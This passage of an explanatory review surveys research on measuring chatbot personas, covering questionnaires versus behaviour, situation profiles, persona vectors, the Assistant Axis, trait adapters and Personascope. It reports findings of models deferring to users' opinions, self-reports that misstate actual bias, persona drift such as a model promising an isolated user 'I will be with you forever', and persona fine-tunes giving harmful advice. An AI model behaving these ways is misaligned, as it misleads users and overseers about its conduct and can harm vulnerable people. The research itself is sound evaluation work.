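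Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, used response probabilities in place of observed behaviour. They took 104 real questions from users and advice columns, each with five prewritten responses, and calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce each response. An earlier study had linked the responses to traits by asking 681 people how closely each one matched their own thinking. The 2025 study ranked the Big Five within each model by the average log-probability of the responses linked to each trait.

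Two Big Five questionnaires gave similar rankings, with an average rank correlation of .77. The ranking from probabilities correlated only .26 with one questionnaire and .11 with the other. Models also gave similar answers to items for the same trait on the longer questionnaire, but the probabilities for same-trait items were not similar. Song and colleagues suggest that models recognise what a questionnaire item measures. When they asked models whether an item measured a given trait, the models' F1 score was .84 on the longer questionnaire and .10 on the scenarios. An F1 score of 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

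The method also has problems. A response counts towards a trait if its correlation with people's scores on that trait is above .3 or below -.3, and the published formula does not reverse-score responses with negative correlations. A reply that disagreeable people prefer could therefore raise a model's agreeableness score. The probability of a whole response also normally falls with each added word, so a trait could rank low because its responses are long. Either flaw would weaken the agreement with questionnaires even if the questionnaires were accurate. Each model's ranking also covers only five traits, which is a very small sample. The study is better evidence that questionnaire items reveal what they measure than that self-reports mispredict behaviour.

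### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *The Personality Illusion*, suspected that the earlier tests had been too hard because they asked about broad traits and then measured one narrow behaviour in a new conversation. The new study used the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's actions depend on their intentions, and that their intentions depend on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. The study's items name the act and the setting. For example, a model about to play the card game would rate "I intend to flip cards carefully" rather than "I see myself as someone who is cautious".

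Eleven models answered such items and then did one of four tasks in the same conversation. The instructions did not tell them to be consistent. For each model, the researchers varied the randomness setting, the random seed and the system prompt, and calculated the correlation between self-report and behaviour across those runs. On three tasks, the average correlation was .40, within the usual range for people's intentions and behaviour. For Big Five items, the correlation was no higher than .07 on the same tasks.

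The researchers then repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The last column below shows how closely a model's behaviour matched across the two versions.

| Task | Self-report with behaviour, same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Giving in to a user's opinion | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
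| Risk-taking with cards | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The second row shows how giving the questionnaire and the behaviour test in one conversation can distort the results. The models described themselves in much the same way in both versions (a correlation of .59), but their behaviour changed completely once the questionnaire was gone. Each model had answered questions about either relying on independent judgment or deferring when uncertain. In a single conversation those questions are part of the prompt, and models tend to adopt a policy that someone asks them to evaluate. A library's visitors start a new conversation, so a test in the same conversation as the questionnaire would be a poor measure of how easily the library's chatbot gives in to them.

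The two versions also affect how strong the correlations are as evidence. Each correlation is based on about 54 runs, from 27 combinations of settings with two questionnaires. If a model endorses one policy over its opposite and acts accordingly, that single difference can produce a high correlation, so the 54 runs are not 54 independent tests.

Honesty provides the strongest support for self-report, because most of the relationship between self-report and behaviour remained after the separation. Kocielnik and colleagues still call the result provisional, since the two honesty policies were not true opposites and one of the checks did not work for these policies. The result also depends on using the attitude scale. In the main text, they treat it as the theoretically preferred scale for honesty, but in the appendix they name perceived control instead.

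On stereotyped associations, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more biased answers. The researchers had expected this pattern from research on people and count it as support for their theory. The pattern is stable, and someone who knew about it could use it to predict bias, but anyone who took the self-reports at face value would wrongly expect these models to be less biased.

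The averages also combine widely differing results from individual models. Within the same conversation, the overall correlation was .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across separate conversations, it stayed clearly positive only for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. Giving the models personas did not produce a clearly positive correlation for any of the other nine. Personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in three quarters of cases, but without a corresponding change in behaviour.

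### Whether these conditions explain the failures

According to Kocielnik and colleagues, self-reports predict behaviour when the items name the specific behaviour and the model can still see its answers. When the model can't see its answers, self-reports predict behaviour only if something more lasting than the prompt, such as training, determines that behaviour. The table compares the studies on the first two conditions.

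| Study | Items match the conduct? | Same conversation? | Compared across | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Personality Illusion* | No | No | Runs of one model | Right direction about half the time |
| Song and colleagues | No | No | Traits within one model | Rank correlations of .11 and .26 (Big Five) |
| Contreras | Partly | No | 25 models | .09 on average |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Yes | Apparently not | 25 models | Often the wrong order |
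| Kocielnik and colleagues | Yes | Both tested | Runs of one model | .40 together on three tasks, mixed apart |

The first two failures are expected given the conditions, but the other two are harder to explain. Training shapes behaviour like guardedness, and raters could see stable differences in it, so self-reports should have had a reasonable chance of predicting it even in separate conversations. Contreras's statements may have failed because they describe a general tendency rather than an act in a named setting. That can't explain the failure in the advice study, where each scenario came from the statement it tested. Behaviour in that study was also stable, with a model giving the same recommendation more than 90% of the time on average, even on dilemmas that split people evenly.

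The researchers' own results show a further weakness in the condition about lasting behaviour. Behaviour was about as consistent between conversations for risk-taking (.41) as for honesty (.45), but in separate conversations self-reports correlated .12 with risk-taking and .53 with honesty. Behaviour may need to be stable for a self-report to predict it, but stability clearly isn't enough. With four tasks, it's also hard to say beforehand which behaviours will meet the condition.

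The studies also differ in what they compare. Correlations across runs of one model show whether it acts more boldly in the runs where it calls itself bolder, which is relevant to a library testing prompts for a chatbot it already has. A library choosing between two models needs comparisons across models, and the sources disagree about these. Kocielnik and colleagues state that differences in models' self-reports correspond to differences in their behaviour, and they consider self-report useful for choosing a model. The results from Contreras and from the advice study suggest the opposite. Until somebody resolves this, a questionnaire item about the exact behaviour is worth including, but a good answer to it is not a reason to skip testing the behaviour itself.

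### Predicting replies that the raters never read

The evidence so far doesn't show whether outside raters' trait ratings predict a chatbot's behaviour. Ratings can describe the transcripts perfectly and still be a poor guide to the next conversation. Four of the five studies can't be used to test this because they collected no trait ratings from outside raters, but Contreras's data provide a partial answer.

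People read roughly 12 of each model's 100 replies, while the judges and the word counts covered all 100. If people's impressions applied only to the replies they had read, those impressions should match the judges' scores much less closely when the scores also cover the replies people hadn't read.

| Trait | People with judges, same 300 replies | People with judges, all 2,500 replies |
|---|---|---|
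| Guardedness | .78 | .63 |
| Responsiveness | .62 | .59 |
| Boldness | .57 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .53 | .53 |
| Deference | .38 | .25 |

The correlations fall only a little for most traits. Contreras chose the 300 replies to cover a wide range of judge scores, which probably raised the figures in the middle column, so the real drop may be even smaller. Ratings of a dozen replies therefore seem to provide some information about the other 88. For every model, those 88 included answers to at least one prompt that no rater had seen it answer.

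But the judges' scores are ratings too, and the judges may like the same models as people do. The word count is better evidence because liking can't affect it. People's verbosity ratings, based on the few replies they read, correlated .44 with the average length of all the replies. Those ratings were very noisy (reliability .31), and correcting for the noise gives a correlation of .44 / √.31 = .79. More readers should therefore improve the prediction a good deal. Verbosity is easy to rate, though, because a reader can see a reply's length at a glance. And all 100 replies came from the same 20 prompts, so the data don't show whether a chatbot that seems cautious about restaurants will be cautious about medicines.

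The Hamburg raters' impressions of medical school applicants predicted how well the applicants did on communication tests 18 months later, but only weakly.

A library consortium with a range of chatbots could run the missing test. Readers would rate each chatbot's patience from ordinary conversations about loans and opening hours. A librarian who hadn't seen the ratings would then put 20 awkward requests to every chatbot and count how many it handled civilly and helpfully. If both measures had a reliability of about .7 and the true correlation between patience in ordinary and awkward conversations were .6, the observed correlation should be around .42. With 20 chatbots, the 95% interval would run from about zero to .73, so the consortium would need considerably more chatbots for a firm answer.

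The readers should also rate honesty. If the honesty ratings predict the count of civil replies as well as the patience ratings do, asking about patience has added nothing. A library with only two chatbots can't calculate these correlations, but it can still put the 20 awkward requests to both and compare the counts.

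## Testing ratings against structural descriptions of the persona

Two chatbots can give the same number of civil replies in opposite ways, so a count doesn't show how a persona is organised. A structural description is meant to capture that organisation. It can be a pattern of responses across situations, or a set of directions in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading and writing) or in its weights (the numbers it learned in training). If such a description matched readers' ratings, that would be good evidence for the ratings, unless the description came from the same trait words and judges.

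### Same average, opposite habits

People's personalities seem stable even though their behaviour changes from one situation to the next. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) argues that these changes follow a stable pattern of the form "if this situation, then that response". In this theory, people differ in which expectations, feelings and goals come to mind easily, and in how these connect with one another and with features of the situation.

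*Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality* (Mischel, Shoda and Mendoza-Denton, 2002) points out that researchers usually average a person's behaviour across situations, treating the situations as noise. The invented warmth scores below show what such an average can leave out.

| Situation | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor makes friendly small talk | 5 | 2 |
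| A visitor asks about opening hours | 4 | 3 |
| A visitor doesn't understand the answer | 3 | 4 |
| A visitor is angry about a fine | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Chatbots A and B have identical scores for "warm", but A is warm to people who are already cheerful, and B is warm to people in difficulty. A library that cares about the visitor with the fine should choose B, but it couldn't tell that from the scores.

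The two averages are identical only because the four situations count equally. If small talk and opening hours each make up 40% of the conversations and the other two situations 10% each, A averages 4.1 and B averages 2.9. On a complaints line with the proportions reversed, A averages 2.9 and B averages 4.1. Neither chatbot has changed, so a difference in average warmth may only reflect the mix of conversations.

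Mendoza-Denton and Mischel found in *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception* that people infer a target's motives and traits from the target's if-then pattern. Readers who saw all four situations might call A "ingratiating" and B "kind", but someone given only the adjective scores can't recover the pattern.

A pattern belongs to the persona only if it recurs. To check this, the library could give every chatbot 20 differently worded versions of each situation, make one profile from the odd-numbered replies and another from the even-numbered ones, and correlate the two. It should first subtract the average of all the chatbots in each situation, because being cooler with angry visitors doesn't distinguish a chatbot if they all do it. If single replies vary by about one point, an average of 20 will typically be off by 1 / √20 = .22, so differences as large as those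 in the table would be easy to see.

Researchers have begun to propose such profiles for AI. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* suggests using task types and role settings as the situations. *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025), which is about assessing people, argues that one context brings out only one conditional expression of a personality, which is a reason to use several.

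A trait adjective can also describe one kind of response well and another badly. *More Than Just Style* (2026), a benchmark for personality prompts, separately tests how a model interprets a situation, what it chooses when the options and consequences are fixed, and how it responds to other participants. A chatbot could seem "warm" because it recognises that a visitor is upset and apologises nicely, yet still quote the rule when it could have offered a payment plan.

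### How to extract a persona vector

The other kind of structural description comes from inside the model. At each of its layers, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, and many traits seem to correspond roughly to a direction in the space of such lists. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, use what has become the standard procedure for finding one:

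1. Write prompts that tell the model to show a trait and prompts that tell it not to.
2. Ask the model the same questions under both sets of prompts. One of their questions for "patient" comes from a pupil who can't tell whether 30 is bigger than 13.
3. At a chosen layer, average the activations over each reply.
4. Average these over all the replies that show the trait, do the same for those that don't, and subtract the second average from the first.

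The persona vector is the average activations for the patient replies minus the average for the impatient ones. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the patient replies average (5, 4) and the impatient ones (1, 2), the vector is (4, 2). Researchers can add a multiple of this vector to the activations to steer the model, or measure how far the activations during a new reply lie in its direction.

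Zeng and colleagues steered two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, toward each of 53 traits and sorted the traits by how the models responded. A trait is "natural" if a judge scores it at 70 or more out of 100 without steering and the strongest steering adds no more than 10 points. It is "steerable" if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10. The rest are "intractable". All nine traits related to working on tasks, such as "resourceful" and "goal-oriented", were natural in both models.

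A failed extraction doesn't prove that a trait is missing. Extracting an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b failed because the model refused to write "evil" replies, which left nothing to subtract from. But a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model still worked in the original.

The scores agree with one outside assessment, but that agreement may not confirm them. A psychologist who hadn't seen the scores marked 7 of 17 traits as desirable in clinicians. Six of these seven were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits was. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models' defaults follow the norms of their training. They may well be right, but a halo effect in the judge would produce the same match, and the judge was gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models under study.

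### Scoring a trait by interpolation

A persona vector doesn't by itself say how warm a model is. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, turn it into a score by placing the model's ordinary behaviour between two extremes. They collect replies under a prompt that promotes the trait, one that discourages it and a neutral one. A judge scores the two extreme sets from 0 to 100, and these scores become the anchors. The activations then determine where the neutral replies fall between them:

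position = (n · v) / (v · v)

score = low anchor + position × (high anchor − low anchor)

Here v is the persona vector, n is the average neutral activation minus the average activation under the discouraging prompt, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Suppose v is (4, 2), as before, and the neutral replies also average (4, 2). Subtracting the average under the discouraging prompt, (1, 2), gives n = (3, 0). The position is then (3 × 4 + 0 × 2) / (4 × 4 + 2 × 2) = 12 / 20 = .6. If the anchors are 20 and 90, the score is 20 + .6 × 70 = 62.

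The scores were very stable when Ma and colleagues varied the questions. Qwen 2.5 7B's extraversion score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 15.3 when a judge scored its replies directly and 10.5 and 12.8 on two self-report questionnaires. Its neuroticism score varied by 0.8 points, compared with 18.1 on the shorter questionnaire.

However, the judge never scores the neutral replies, which are the only ones that show how the model normally behaves. The activations are supposed to supply that information, but the published anchors suggest they supply little of it. The table gives the results for Qwen with English prompts.

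| Trait | Low anchor | High anchor | Halfway between | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 69.5 | 98.0 | 83.8 | 83.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 74.0 | 99.0 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| Extraversion | 15.0 | 75.5 | 45.3 | 42.9 |
| Agreeableness | 80.5 | 98.5 | 89.5 | 93.4 |
| Neuroticism | 14.0 | 64.5 | 39.3 | 36.6 |

Every final score is within four points of the midpoint between its two anchors, so averaging the anchors and ignoring the activations would give nearly the same profile. The method also limits the position between the anchors to a range of 0 to 1, so Qwen's agreeableness score had to fall between 80.5 and 98.5, however Qwen behaved. The judge gave 80.5 to replies written under a prompt to avoid agreeableness, so either Qwen hardly followed the prompt or the judge was very lenient.

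As evidence of validity, Ma and colleagues report that their profiles correlate .95 to .99 with the judge's direct scores and about .9 with self-reports. Each correlation covers only the five traits of one model. Most assistants score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, so almost any two of their profiles will correlate highly. Qwen's interpolated profile correlates .95 with the judge's direct scores for Qwen, but .98 with those for Llama 3 8B. A library choosing between these two models would learn little from such a correlation.

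Ma and colleagues have made their claims for the method more modest. In their January preprint, they criticised questionnaires for confusing performed personas with "intrinsic dispositions". In the published version, they write instead of behavioural bias under a particular protocol and say that the method does not establish personality as an entity. That version also includes mathematical results about combining persona vectors, but these assume that trait scores change almost linearly for small shifts in the activations, so they can't show that traits work that way.

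### Trait directions that detect but barely steer

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for directions that track degrees of a trait rather than its two extremes. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain each answer. As Tony Soprano, for example, the model disagreed that it felt little concern for others. The answers gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations served as a description of the character. They then had the model answer ten everyday questions in line with each description and recorded its activations.

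For each trait and layer, they used linear regression to fit:

trait score = w · a + b

The list a contains the activations, b is a constant, and w contains one weight for each activation. These weights form the direction. When the researchers prompted the model with adjectives that psychologists use as markers of a trait, the directions cleanly separated adjectives for the high end of the trait from those for the low end.

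Steering worked on a task that resembles a questionnaire. The model had to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones, and stronger steering moved its choices from one group to the other. But five of the ten statements came from the questionnaire used to derive the steering direction. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no effect at any strength tested. The researchers saw little change in open-ended replies, though they only read them and didn't score them.

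The weak steering may be partly due to the method, because Frising and Balcells changed the activations only at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the prompt. *PERSONA*, by contrast, substantially changed the character of open-ended replies. The success at detection is also weaker evidence about the model's persona than it seems. A direction that separates "talkative" from "quiet" follows the meaning of trait words in the prompt, and a model that handles English well should have such a direction whether or not its default persona is talkative.

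The trait scores came from Llama itself, so the regression found directions that represent the characters as Llama rates them. Geng and colleagues' volunteers had already rated 2,000 fictional characters. Using ratings like these instead would test whether the directions also match human impressions.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) began with a large collection of characters and looked for the main differences between them, whereas the studies described so far began with a trait and looked for a direction. The team used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 roles, from "consultant" to "leviathan". Three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answered 240 questions under five prompts for each role, giving 1,200 replies per role. After a judge removed replies that didn't take on the role, the team averaged the activations from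 the rest to get that role's vector.

The researchers then used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the directions along which the vectors differ most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the differences between roles. The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with the roles' positions on it correlating above .92 between models. Evaluators and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The default persona was also close to the evaluators' end, but it was nearer the middle on the other leading components.

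Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default persona minus the average of the role vectors. A model's position on this axis measures how far its current persona is from its default one.

They repeated the analysis with vectors for 240 traits. The table shows some of the words at each end of the first three components.

| Component | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
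| 1 | methodical, calm / edgy, whimsical | calm, solemn / mercurial, edgy | diplomatic, supportive / flippant, petty |
| 2 | literal, efficient / charismatic, curious | literal, grounded / eloquent, artistic | reserved, detached / dramatic, poetic |
| 3 | accommodating, empathetic / dominant, arrogant | benevolent, forgiving / cynical, erudite | casual, empathetic / technical, erudite |

The first component mixes conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, so the components do not match the Big Five. It could be the general evaluative factor that Saucier and Goldberg describe, with favourable words at one end. In Llama it looks much like that factor, but in Gemma and Qwen it looks more like restraint, because it contrasts "solemn" with "whimsical", and "solemn" is not clearly the more favourable word. Extracting vectors for Peabody's sets of words, such as "cautious", "timid",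 "bold" and "rash", would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Words related to warmth are most prominent on the third component. In Goldberg's account, the opposite of warmth is hostility, but in Llama "empathetic" and "forgiving" are at the opposite end from "technical" and "erudite". A library that asks for a more scholarly chatbot might therefore get one that is less warm. Lu and colleagues didn't test this, however, and interpreted the components by reading the words at each end.

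The trait components depend on the choice of words, as they do in human studies. The role components depend less on trait words but may still come mostly from ordinary text. Gemma's base model, which has no training as an assistant, produced almost identical components when it processed the same replies. Peabody's judges produced factors resembling the Big Five from the meanings of words alone, and a language model could learn from books that consultants and bards are different sorts of people.

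The axis is more convincing because it predicts harmful answers, which are not part of the map. For each model, the researchers created 2,750 conversation openings in which the model played a role and answered a harmless question. They then continued each opening 440 separate times, using a different harmful request each time. The further the opening was from the Assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer (absolute correlations of .39 to .52). Distance alone doesn't determine the outcome, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from that end and "demon" led to more harmful answers.

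Lu and colleagues also kept Qwen's and Llama's activations along the axis from falling below a typical Assistant level. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous persona, without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

Position on the axis also varied with the situation, much as Mischel and Shoda would expect. In conversations with simulated users, all three models stayed near the Assistant end for coding and writing but drifted away in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position. In one conversation with an increasingly isolated user, Qwen promised "I will be with you forever" and did not encourage the user to see other people. A reader might well rate that reply as warm, just as they would a reply that helped the user find a friend, so the rating would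 not show the change in persona that the axis detects.

None of the three models was among the most capable when the study appeared, and the users were simulated. Lu and colleagues also relate the axis to behaviour rather than to people's trait ratings, so the study doesn't show whether readers notice drift.

### Traits in the model's weights

Steering changes a model's activations only while it runs. In 2026, another project stored traits in adapters, which are small sets of weight changes that developers can add to a model or remove. The researchers wrote a short constitution for the high end and the low end of each Big Five trait and trained ten adapters for Llama 3.1 8B. They then repeated the work with Qwen and Gemma models.

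Every adapter changed its own trait more than it changed the other traits. Doubling the numbers in an adapter strengthened its effect, multiplying them by −1 roughly reversed it, and adding two adapters produced both traits at once. This regularity suggests that the adapters capture something systematic, but the trait scores came from an LLM judge and a multiple-choice questionnaire.

An eleventh adapter served as a control. Its constitution told the model not to change on any of the five traits, but the adapter still changed the model's behaviour. It had almost as much effect as the high-agreeableness adapter on how often the model wrongly apologised when a user challenged a correct answer. Without the control, the whole effect would have seemed to come from agreeableness.

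The adapters also show that a trait word can mislead. Lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests, though a less agreeable chatbot sounds like one that would comply with fewer. The constitution's definition of agreeableness covered both compliance and concern for others, and one can't tell from the word alone which will prevail when a request is harmful.

The same researchers looked for traits they hadn't named in advance. They had Llama 3.1 8B hold 2,500 conversations of 15 turns with simulated users, and randomly assigned each user one of 25 types and one of 100 scenarios. After each conversation, the model answered 72 two-option questions. A factor analysis of the answers produced four factors, which the researchers named Tone, Initiative, Didacticism and Epistemic Caution. Cronbach's alpha ranged from .72 to .87, and the factors partly reappeared with other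 models. An adapter trained to raise Initiative raised it but also lowered Epistemic Caution.

This is closer to a vocabulary made for models, although the 72 questions still limited what the analysis could find, and the answers are self-reports. All 2,500 conversations came from one model, so the differences between them must come from the users, the scenarios and chance. The four factors therefore describe how one model varies across situations. They may not be the best dimensions for comparing two chatbots, just as how one person's mood varies over a week needn't match how people differ from each other.

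### Four versions of Voldemort

An adjective score also can't show how much a persona changes a model's behaviour beyond the way it talks. Berczi, Kim and colleagues released Personascope in June 2026 to measure this. It runs 30 test items on a persona and has GPT-4.1 judge the replies, which produces two main scores. Persona-Adoption Depth measures how consistently the model speaks as the persona, including when someone asks it to stop. Value Drift measures how much its behaviour changes on questions that involve values.

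Four versions of GPT-4.1 were given the persona of Lord Voldemort, one through examples in the prompt, one through a short instruction and two through different types of fine-tuning. All four claimed to be Voldemort when asked who they were. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made from examples refused, one fine-tuned version suggested restrictive media laws, and the other suggested finding compromising material. A rating based on how the four versions introduce themselves would miss these differences.

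Some personas in the study combined deep adoption with little drift, and one based on the scientist Marie Curie was both deeply adopted and harmless. No persona combined shallow adoption with a large change in behaviour. But nearly all of them had a name and an identity for the model to adopt. The study didn't include personas defined only by an instruction such as "never waive a fine", which can change a chatbot's decisions without giving it a new identity.

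Personascope also can't replace a general description of character. Five of the six components of Value Drift measure refusals and alignment, so Value Drift would barely change if a chatbot became colder or more pedantic. The wording of the items also strongly affects scores. One fine-tuned version scored .80 on an item with a leading question and .00 when the question was open. Berczi and colleagues now use open questions for their main results and describe the project as work in progress.

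### Where the agreement comes from

Internal measures of a trait usually depend on earlier judgements by people or models about what the trait means. To find the "warm" direction in a chatbot's activations, for example, a judge may first select replies that count as warm. If that judge, or one with similar training, also rates the chatbot, its idea of warmth affects both the rating and the internal measure, as with the humour judge that rewards exclamation marks. A high warmth rating and activations far along the "warm" direction are then not independent evidence that the chatbot is warm.

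The resulting correlation can be high because both measures pick up something other than the trait. Suppose real warmth and a chatty style are unrelated, and the judge's rating and the position along the direction each depend on warmth with a weight of .5 and on style with a weight of .7. If all four variables have a variance of 1, the two measures correlate .5 × .5 + .7 × .7 = .74, and style accounts for about two thirds of that. Checking the judge's ratings against people's doesn't solve the problem if people also mistake chattiness for warmth.

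The studies differ in how much they depend on trait words.

| Study | What defines the direction or dimension | What the researchers check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Prompts for and against each Big Five trait | Judge's trait scores and self-reports |
| Frising and Balcells | The model's questionnaire answers for fictional characters | Trait adjectives and questionnaire statements |
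| Zeng and colleagues | Prompts for and against 53 named traits | Judge's trait scores, and a psychologist's view of 17 traits |
| Lu and colleagues | Differences between the default persona and many roles | Harmful answers, role-play and tests of ability |

Only the Assistant Axis avoids trait words in both its definition and its main tests. Language models still listed the roles, filtered the replies and judged the harm, but judging whether an answer helps with a crime leaves less room for interpretation than judging warmth.

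Better evidence could come from directions that researchers find without trait labels. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break activations into many features without using labels. But in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs*, Courtis and Hu (2026) then chose the features that differed most between when the model did and didn't express a named Big Five trait, so their selection still depended on trait labels. To avoid this, a researcher would record activations from ordinary conversations with many personas, extract the main components, and only then check whether any match readers' warmth ratings.

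The researcher should choose the component using half of the personas and test it on the other half, because a search through enough components will find one that matches by luck. If there are 20 unrelated components and each has a 5% chance of a significant correlation, the chance of at least one is 1 − .95²⁰ = 64%.

Interventions are useful when researchers predict the effect beforehand and the prediction could fail. Steering along "warm" and finding higher warmth scores from the same judge is a weak test. A stronger prediction would be that steering makes the library's chatbot respond civilly to rude visitors more often, leaves its answers about opening hours equally accurate, and increases civility more than steering along a random direction of the same size. The adapter project's control shows why such comparisons matter.

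Even a successful intervention shows only that pushing a model in some direction changes its behaviour, not that ordinary chatbots differ in that direction. Zeng and colleagues also cite a proof that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that one correct vector can't be determined from the effects of steering.

The remaining test is whether the direction predicts behaviour that played no part in finding it. The harmful requests in the Assistant Axis study come close to this, because the researchers measured the model's position before it saw the request. A test for warmth would measure each chatbot's position during routine conversations, then use that position to predict how many of the 20 awkward requests the chatbot will handle civilly. Activations are available only for models whose developers release the weights, so a library that rents a chatbot from a company would have to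 rely on situation profiles, which need only transcripts.

It also matters whether the internal measure predicts anything that the readers' ratings don't. Suppose both correlate .50 with the count of civil replies. If they correlate .90 with each other, using both to predict the count raises the correlation only to .51. If they correlate .20 with each other, it rises to .65. An internal measure that agrees almost perfectly with the ratings adds almost nothing to the prediction, and researchers still have to find out whether the agreement comes from the persona or from a shared idea of what the adjective means.
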